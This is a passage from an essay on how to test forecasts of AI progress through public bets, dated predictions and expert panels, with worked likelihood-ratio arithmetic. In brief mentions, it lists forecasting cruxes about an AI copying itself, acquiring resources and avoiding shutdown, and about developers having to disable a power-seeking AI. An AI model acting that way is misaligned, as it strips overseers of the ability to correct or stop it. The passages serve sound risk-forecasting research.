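The overlap has also shrunk since the article appeared. At that time the AI 2027 authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Since November 2026 Lifland and his colleagues have given roughly even odds to AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably put the probability near zero, so the camps now disagree sharply about what will happen in little more than a year. If the fast scenario gives such AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and the slow view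 gives it almost none, a forecaster who put 30% on the fast scenario should drop to about 18% if the AI hasn't arrived by then. If it has, the slow view will be mostly refuted.

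## Bets and dated public claims

Two people who want to bet need a yes-or-no question with a deadline, which is the kind of question Narayanan distrusts. They have to agree on the wording, the date and a judge before they know the result. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, for example, the opponents used the rules of a Metaculus question without its requirement that the AI be open-source, and chose Zvi Mowshowitz to settle any dispute.

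The odds also give some idea of how far apart the two people are. Someone who stakes $1,000 against $3,000 breaks even on average if she has a 25% chance of winning. By accepting the bet, she implies that her chance is at least 25%, and her opponent implies that it is lower, but neither shows by how much. People who publish their probabilities reveal more, whether or not they also bet.

### The Olympiad gold medal

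In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed about how soon an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students work on six hard problems. They staked only their credibility on the outcome. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%". Christiano invited him to name a higher figure, which would earn him more credit if the AI won, and later treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

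In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result. According to the announcement quoted by Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, an experimental model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won. For someone who had trusted the two men equally, the arithmetic is as follows:

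| Result | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 16% | 8% | 67 to 33 |
| No gold | 84% | 92% | 48 to 52 |

A machine won gold at one of the hardest mathematics contests in the world, but the likelihood ratio between the two men's forecasts was only 2. Both had thought the result improbable, so neither can claim that events went as he expected.

Christiano measured credit in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. Yudkowsky earned one bit, and would have lost about an eighth of a bit if no AI had won. An observer needs odds of 19 to 1, or about 4.2 bits, to reach 95% trust in one forecaster. If 16% is the right probability for bets like this one, Yudkowsky gains an average of 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or 0.05 bits per bet, so the observer needs about 85 independent bets. If the two men's forecasts had been 67% and 33%, the average gain would have been a third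 of a bit, and 13 bets would be enough. Christiano said he would have preferred a question on which his forecast was closer to 50%.

Even 67 to 33 is probably too large a shift. A reader objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano agreed that the bet partly compared a few hours of thought on each side. A two-person bet also can't show that both forecasts were too low. Soon after the post appeared, a reader on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, bet the price down from 58% to 40%. An observer who had started with equal trust in a 40% forecast, Yudkowsky's and Christiano's would have ended with 63% of that trust in the 40% forecast, 25% in Yudkowsky's and 13% in Christiano's.

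Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his views. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. A silver medal would have raised neither. His statement is very nearly a complete update condition. The first increase implies a likelihood ratio of 2. Because he gave gold only an 8% chance, conservation of expected evidence means that a failure to win gold should have lowered his 25% to just under 24%.

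He named no judge, and the wording was less precise than it seemed. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, but Christiano's final version required an AI built before the contest. On the page for the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano called this the largest point of confusion. If an AI had first reached that level in autumn 2025, after the contest, each man could have claimed to have won.

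The terms also didn't distinguish between specialised and general AI. A former medallist pointed out that five of the six problems in 2015 would have suited specialised solvers, so a machine could have scored 35 of the 42 points without any general ability. OpenAI used a general reasoning model, which is much better evidence of broad progress. Christiano had separately put a 4% chance on an AI solving the hardest problem, which he thought was a better test. That didn't happen in 2025, when the gold-winning models all failed problem 6, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

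### An offer to people with short timelines

In April 2022 a forum post put the chance above 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Two researchers who disagreed, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven events would happen. They offered even odds for the start of 2026, or three to one in their own favor for the start of 2030. Matthew Barnett later reviewed the list with some embarrassment:

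| Event | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing already scores 25% |
| A training run costing $1 billion, or using 10^30 operations | The existing trend would get there in time |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems | Incorrect code can pass the tests |
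| Olympiad gold | Probably easier than Christiano thought |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes | Still a good prediction |
| A Tesla that makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Many people drive further than that in a lifetime |

The bet was worse for the side betting against the events because only two of the seven had to happen. If each had a 30% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least two would be 67%. All seven depend on progress in AI, so they aren't independent and the true figure would be lower, but betting against a list of individually unlikely events can still be a poor bet.

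Two people accepted bets. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 bet, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, though he thought he hadn't strictly lost, and Tamay Besiroglu conceded that December.

One reader argued that Barnett should now accept the view he had bet against. He refused, though he had moved his median date for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047. He had several reasons for the change, some of which he gave in *Updating my AI timelines* in December 2022, so it wasn't all due to the bet. He was right not to adopt the opposing view completely. When he accepted the 2030 bet, he already thought he would more likely than not lose it, and took it because the odds were good. If he had a 55% chance of losing in a world of slow progress and 95% in a world of fast progress, losing would favor the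 fast world by a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. The list also mixed two kinds of evidence. By about 2025 AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics tests, but neither the dishwashing robot nor the self-driving car had met its condition. Separate bets on software and on the physical world would have shown that Barnett was badly wrong about software but reasonable about the physical world.

### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

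Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, chose much harder tests. Gary Marcus doubts that today's methods will lead to AGI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expects fast progress. On 30 December 2024 they agreed that Brundage would win if AI could do eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

- follow the plot of a new film, and know when to laugh;
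- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventions;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases;
- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
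- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
- turn mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

They left out physical tasks. A panel that both men accept will decide, and may take months. A task counts if AI could do it with around $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried.

AI can fail at only two tasks, so even if it does everything else, it must manage at least one of the three prize-level ones. The test for proofs is also strict. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the two men suggested 20 papers from different fields, all of which the AI must convert correctly. An AI that converted each paper correctly 95% of the time would pass only 36% of the time.

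Brundage stakes $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so if money were his only motive, he should be at least 91% sure of winning. Marcus could rationally accept even if he thought Brundage would probably win, which is why both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both also promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Marcus then made a shorter-term prediction that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged him correct and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. Taylor's assessment is now a year old. Redwood Research reported Greenblatt's finding, from the spring of 2026, that AI could do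 months of work on software projects much larger than 10,000 lines, but with various bugs, so even the coding task remained in doubt. The panel has not ruled on anything, and its verdict may well depend on what it considers a prize-worthy book or discovery.

### Making "powerful AI by early 2027" checkable

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Greenblatt made this prediction checkable in a post for Redwood Research that autumn. He defined powerful AI as AI that could do virtually all of three kinds of work: AI research, the remote part of scientific research at any one company in most fields, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

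Anthropic had given no probability. Some of its statements suggested more than 50% and others about 25%, so Greenblatt assumed about 50%. His own figure was 6%. An observer who initially trusted both equally would favor Anthropic 89 to 11 if the prediction came true and Greenblatt 65 to 35 if it failed. This disagreement is far more informative than the Olympiad one. But if Anthropic meant 25%, the observer would favor Greenblatt by only 56 to 44 after a failure, and the company can suggest afterwards that it meant 25%.

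Greenblatt didn't want to wait until 2027, so he worked out what would have to happen first. He took the AI 2027 scenario, compressed its remaining steps into about 60% of the time, and counted back from powerful AI in March 2027:

| Date | What AI does at the company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completes one-day tasks |
| June 2026 | Makes them almost 3 times as fast and usually completes two-week tasks |
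| September 2026 | Makes them about 5 times as fast and usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Does virtually all AI research |

He expected progress three or four times slower than this, with AI reaching the March level only by December. He said that if the June milestones were met on time, his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 would rise from 6% to about 15%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.8. If progress fell between his forecast and the proposed timeline, he would move his forecast earlier, and he thought Anthropic should move its forecast later.

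The March milestone was nearly met. METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, and Cotra reports that the model solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though only four reliably. Greenblatt estimated that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks, which would put them at four to six hours. That length is most of a working day, and the model reached it nine months before he expected. He raised his probability that AI would do all AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

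The later milestones are harder to judge. Success on months of easily checked programming doesn't show that AI could do the same with typical company tasks. On speed, the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October would easily pass the September mark if it was real. Greenblatt had written that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only around 70%, which is close to the increase METR attributed to AI. The staff's figure is therefore more plausible than it looks next to the company's measured pace, although one rule of thumb can't confirm it. In a later post listed by Wiblin, Greenblatt said he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos had actually made Anthropic's employees four times as productive.

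The December milestone seems to have been missed, since METR described engineers working much faster with AI rather than being replaced by it. Overall, AI progress has been much faster than Greenblatt forecast but slower than Anthropic's prediction required. In that case, he wanted both sides to change their views.

### Dated claims for 2025 and 2027

Most public claims about AI are never graded. Jessica Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025 and found one correct (Marcus's) and one partly correct. Nine of the other ten overestimated what AI would do. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test on which the best score was about 37%.

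Taylor collected claims that people had volunteered, whereas Todd, who found that almost everyone had underestimated progress, scored groups of people who had answered set questions. This difference could explain why their results seem to conflict, because Taylor notes that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to volunteer claims. Her list is better evidence about public claims than about forecasting in general. A simple "false" is also too harsh for the 60% forecast, which should fail four times in ten. It is too lenient for the technologist David Patterson, who saw "zero chance" that AI would not be able to do all jobs by the end of 2026, because anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens loses all credit against a rival who gave it even 1%.

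Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025. Taylor also marked this prediction as false, because she thought the number of lines was the wrong measure. Greenblatt agreed about the measure. Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of only 20% to 40% when AI was probably writing most of their code, so Amodei could have been right about the lines without being right about anything that mattered much.

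Sceptics have made dated claims too. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the programmer Taylor Lunt predicts that by the end of that year AI will not substantially speed up software projects, that no studio will make a game of 2025 quality in a month, and that the market for AI companions will at least double. The last two are fairly easy to check. The first looks doubtful after the coding agents of 2026, though Lunt distrusts programmers' reports of their own productivity and put his own gain below 25%. His prediction "Nothing particularly scary happens" is too vague to judge, and his claim that AI won't make important discoveries "except by accident" would let him dismiss any such discovery as an accident.

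He reasons that the way language models' networks process information prevents them from doing what he calls deep thinking, the unconscious search for new connections that produces good jokes and scientific ideas. If a language model regularly produced original discoveries, that would be strong evidence against his theory, whatever happened to the market for companions.

The author Daniel Jeffries predicted that AI "will not be doing any job a human can do" within a year or two. This could be a bold claim that there will be no job AI can do, or a very safe one that there will be some jobs it can't.

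### Why few people bet, and what they can miss

Barnett was surprised that so few people took his offer, and another reader thought that dozens or hundreds of people with short timelines must have seen it. The terms partly explain the low uptake. Anyone who took the 2030 version risked $1,500 to gain $500 almost eight years later. If they had to set the money aside, even a certain win would have earned them less than 4% a year, so a refusal is weak evidence of what someone believes.

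A fast transition makes the problem worse, because the winner may be dead, or so rich that $500 means nothing. The usual solution is to pay the person betting on a fast transition when the bet is made. The economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky at the start of their bet on the end of the world, and Yudkowsky owes him the winnings if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes a similar bet with a deadline at the end of 2027.

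But someone who needs money before a catastrophe can also borrow it. Suppose a bet gives her €10,000 now, and she owes €20,000 in three years if everyone is still alive. That is equivalent to a loan at 26% a year. With an ordinary loan at 10%, she would owe €13,310, and she wouldn't have to repay that after a catastrophe either. The ordinary loan is better however sure she is of disaster, unless she can't get one or wants the publicity of a bet.

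Opponents can also disagree about whether a bet still stands. A reader who wanted to take Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet proposed cancelling it if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. When OpenAI later said that it had spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, another reader asked whether this counted as a slowdown, and the first reader was unsure.

A bet on whether the AI market will crash, due to be settled at the end of 2026, has more precise terms, but one of its thresholds is out of date. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* gives one side's probability of a crash as about 25% and the other's as about 4%. If there is no crash, someone who had trusted both sides equally should now favor the 4% side by 56 to 44. The side that bet on a crash is almost certain to lose. One of the conditions for a crash was annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, but the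 company's annualized revenue in May 2026 could have fallen by 99% and still been above that line. A threshold defined as a fall from the latest peak would have risen with the market.

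## Studies with panels of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asks many people many forecasting questions. In some studies it has also asked them beforehand how each possible outcome would change their minds. Two of its projects concern the risk that AI will destroy humanity rather than the speed of AI progress, but they are useful here because they measure how much anyone can expect to learn from the answer to a forecasting question.

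### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how they deliberated in several stages over four months. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who forecast the next few years well held particular views about the rest of the century.

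By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened. MATH and MMLU are the tests from Barnett's bet, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
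| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

The superforecasters assigned these results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. On the Olympiad, the experts' forecast nearly matched the one Christiano gave in his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

The four results are far from independent, so their combined ratio is probably closer to the 2 to 4 of a single question. For someone who had trusted both groups equally, that would justify only about 70% to 80% trust in the experts. Multiplying the four ratios as if they were independent would give 98%.

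The two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The errors about AI therefore don't come from a general habit of expecting too little change.

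Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing will change and one that the current trend will continue. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that move slowly. Still, anyone who forecasts AI progress should have a reason for departing from the trend. Todd thinks many of his early forecasts were too slow because he put them halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the older one, and the faster trend continued.

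Accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks, so we can't yet use it to choose between the two groups' forecasts for 2100. More questions fall due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favor if he has, but only about 1.1 in the superforecasters' favor if he hasn't.

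### How much a crux can move people

In April and May 2023 the Institute ran a follow-up in which people who disagreed strongly about AI risk worked together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were concerned about AI and eleven were sceptical. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

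Participants looked for cruxes, which were questions whose answers would change their forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Most of these questions would be answered by 2030. For each crux, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen, and the probability of catastrophe if it did and if it didn't. In effect, they were stating in advance what would change their minds about AI risk.

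Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the cruxes by two measures. The value of information is how much the answer would change one person's forecast on average, weighted by how likely each answer is, so a startling event scores low if it will almost certainly not happen. The value of discrimination is how much the answer would change the gap between two people's forecasts on average.

To make the value of information easier to interpret, they compared each question with an oracle that simply reveals whether the catastrophe happens. At least half of the participants in each camp had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle. The report gives two examples of what such a question looks like:

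| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the crux event | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |

One standard way to measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is in bits:

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

With a forecast of 25%, the concerned participant has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, all of which the oracle would remove. Resolving the crux would leave her with an average of 0.2 × H(6.2%) + 0.8 × H(29.7%), or 0.77 bits, about 5% less. The same calculation for the sceptic gives a reduction of about 9%. Both figures fit the stated range.

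With p(1 − p), a simpler measure of uncertainty, the concerned participant's figure is still about 5%, but the sceptic's falls to 1.4%. Measured in bits, a rise from 0.41% to 3.37% is large because it multiplies the risk by eight, though it adds only three percentage points. Anyone who ranks questions about very unlikely events should therefore say which measure they used. The choice matters less for forecasts of speed, where most people's probabilities are not so close to zero.

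By this standard, the sign in the earlier example is unusually good. It has a 60% chance of appearing in the fast scenario and a 15% chance in the slow one, and it removes about 16% of the uncertainty of someone who starts by giving the fast scenario a 30% chance. People who spent weeks looking for informative questions about risk mostly found much weaker ones.

#### Why the gap hardly closes

The crux that would bring the camps closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The sceptics doubted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would become somewhat less worried if years went by without one.

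Large reductions in disagreement are hard to get, so a reduction of 5% is less disappointing than it sounds. Suppose an enthusiast gives the fast scenario 80% and a sceptic gives it 20%. They agree that a sign has a 50% chance of appearing, and each would move up 12 points if it did and down 12 if it didn't. The enthusiast ends at 92% or 68% and the sceptic at 32% or 8%, so they are still 60 points apart either way. Even if their updates differed in size, conservation of expected evidence means that the gap couldn't shrink on average as long as they agreed on the sign's probability.

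Now suppose the enthusiast thinks the sign 70% likely and the sceptic 30%. The enthusiast would move to 92% if the sign appears and 52% if it doesn't, and the sceptic to 41% or 11%. The gap between them falls to 51 points in the first case and 41 in the second. Opponents should therefore look for events whose likelihood they already disagree about. The workshop that brought the AI 2027 and normal-technology camps together found hardly any such events in the years before 2029.

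The Forecasting Research Institute says in its summary of the project that if one question could remove much of a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. Several questions together might resolve more of it, but the study didn't cover how the cruxes were correlated, so nobody can add up their effects.

The camps also had different cruxes. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI. Answering one side's questions would often leave the other unmoved. Participants in both camps expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. The researchers think people would treat such a change mainly as a sign that surprising information had come to light. A change in peers' views is still a poor update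 condition, because people who all wait for each other may never change their minds.

Actual views moved little during the eight weeks. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had given AI risk since GPT-4, rather than to anything their opponents said.

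Questions about the speed of AI progress can be measured in the same way, but the ranking of cruxes for catastrophe doesn't apply to them. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for catastrophe, yet they are obviously relevant to how fast AI is advancing.

The study also contains some direct evidence about speed. Both camps gave a roughly 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that a long tail of tasks would still need people, or that AI would need much better physical abilities. The wording of the question probably widened the gap. As one reader of the summary objected, it isn't clear whether humans who let AI advisers act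 in their interest count as displaced. Even so, some of the disagreement about speed concerns what happens after AI matches people, and we are unlikely to learn much about that from questions settled by 2030.

### Questions that come from interviews

Researchers can also find informative questions by asking experts what would change their minds before writing the questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person named events that would considerably change their estimate and were at least 10% likely, sometimes given that an earlier event had happened. These branching sequences of possible events are the trees in the title.

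The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with strict resolution criteria. One is, roughly, whether AI systems will take important rights or freedoms away from many people by 2030. It resolves as yes if, for example, AI systems in some country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

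Eight superforecasters then gave each question a probability and said how a yes or a no would change their forecast of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the 75 questions with the ten AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two public platforms. They scored each question as a percentage of the information an oracle would provide, worked this out for each forecaster and averaged the results. These are the five best of each kind:

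| From interviews | Score | From platforms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes many deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Developers succeed in aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |
| AI takes away rights or freedoms | 3.55% | A machine passes a well-known version of the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Emulation of a brain | 0.23% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
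| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). If the two kinds of question were equally informative, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about once in 40 attempts. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

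Answers from eight people can support the claim that these interview questions were more informative to forecasters like them, but they can't establish the factor of nine, because one forecaster can shift the average a lot. If seven forecasters score a question at 0.5% and the eighth at 30%, the average is 4.2%, which isn't close to any of their scores. The eight were also relatively sceptical about AI risk, and they had to make quick judgements about very small probabilities. Since the researchers had filtered the 75 questions down to 13, we don't know how well a typical interview question would have done.

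The factor could be quite different for forecasts of speed. About half of a larger set of platform questions were about the acceleration of AI, compared with 36% of the interview questions. These forecasters found the question of whether machines match human intelligence almost uninformative about extinction, but an answer would nearly settle many arguments about timelines. Popular questions may therefore be much more useful for forecasting speed than they looked here. Of the interview questions in the table, the one about deep-learning revenue is the most useful for this purpose.

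The procedure is also expensive. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, and perhaps using language models for some of the work. AI forecasters would be a cheap source of conditional forecasts. But when the Institute tested them in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. The experts quoted there expect gradual improvement and were preparing a better test in November 2026.

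In a small pilot, METR (2025) worked with the Institute to ask eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and with what effects on society, under several hypothetical conditions. METR wanted to know how people would interpret evidence that AI could automate AI research, and where they disagreed most. The pilot can help identify good cruxes, but 18 participants are too few to show much about how experts in general would update their views.

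### The monthly panel

Since June 2025 the Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey of five or six questions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three surveys. The 339 experts who took part were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Narayanan, who distrusts neat forecasting questions, co-wrote the paper.

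Experts receive $2,000 a year for full participation and can win prizes for accurate forecasts. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, or about eight minutes per question, so they made their judgements far more quickly than participants in the 2023 collaboration did. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those the Institute invited but 28% of respondents, while staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference to the results.

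#### Three scenarios and a confusing question

LEAP describes three levels of progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that helps people work but doesn't replace them. In the moderate scenario, it is an effective collaborator. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. At the end of 2030 each panelist will choose the scenario that fits best, and forecasters now predict what percentage of the panel will choose each. On average the experts predicted 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

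The paper originally described the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why a share of votes differs from a probability. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% will choose it by mistake if it doesn't. She should then expect an average share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10%, or 28%. LEAP scores this kind of question by squared error, so 28% is her best answer. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 10%, because she gives that share a 77% chance.

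With the same error rates, a panelist who answered 23% would be giving rapid progress only about a 16% chance. But nobody knows how many panelists did this arithmetic, and at least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question. The Institute corrected its wording but defended the question, arguing that a prediction about votes can be scored, while people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. That is a good reason to ask it, but titotal is right that the survey should also have asked directly for the chance of rapid progress.

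Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also complained that the slow scenario is quite demanding, which matters more for the slow view. The scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, although slowly and with occasional help. Anyone who expects less than that still has to choose "slow", so a vote for "slow" in 2030 could mean steady progress or almost none. Adding a fourth option below "slow" would fix this.

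#### Forecasts against results

Several of LEAP's shorter-term forecasts can already be compared with what happened. The table lists the panel's forecasts alongside results that Todd, a panel member, collected in October 2026.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
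| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Work assisted by generative AI | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Every result had passed or nearly reached the forecast well before its date. The clearest case is mathematics, where the score passed the experts' figure for 2030 more than four years early. Under the panel's rules, if the problems change, the Institute will try to have models tested on the original set. Other update conditions that rely on a benchmark should copy that rule.

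The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from GPT-5.2's score of 33% on the programming test that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. When the panel made its forecasts, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than those models combined. Five successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 58%. Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15. On any of these readings the experts underestimated progress, but we can't tell by how much.

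The figures for work may not show a miss. LEAP told its panelists that generative AI had assisted 2% of work hours in late 2024, but a later version of the source study raised this to about 4.1%. Someone who predicted 4% from the old figure expected use to double. Use grew by about 40%, from the corrected 4.1% to 5.7%. It ended up higher than people expected, but may well have grown more slowly.

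The time-horizon forecast was usable for the end of 2026 but doubtful after that. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of the year takes 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or about seven months per doubling. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the same panel's median expert forecast for eight hours as 2030, with the superforecasters' median at 2028 and the public's at 2037. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or they hadn't checked one answer against the other. Whether the horizon reaches eight hours before the end of 2027 would be a useful test of which it was.

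Todd underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores would rise, a mistake others may share. When AI improves steadily, these scores tend to grow by a constant factor, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. But he and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

#### The long-run medians

The experts' median forecasts give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, on the condition that it arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that condition an 80% chance. Without the condition, the chance of AGI by 2039 falls to about 20%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), which is in about 2057 on a straight line between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters give a conditional median of 2047. Here too the panel will decide the outcome, since AGI counts as having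 arrived when more than half of the panel's members agree that it exists.

Forecasters' past accuracy offers little help in choosing between these dates and earlier ones. Murphy and colleagues checked whether members of the public who had forecast well in other studies expected faster or slower AI progress. The correlations were all weak, ranging from −0.2 to 0.27. Better forecasters tended to expect less from AI in drug discovery and driverless taxis, but more growth in AI investment and in the use of AI companions.

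### Whether surprised forecasters follow through

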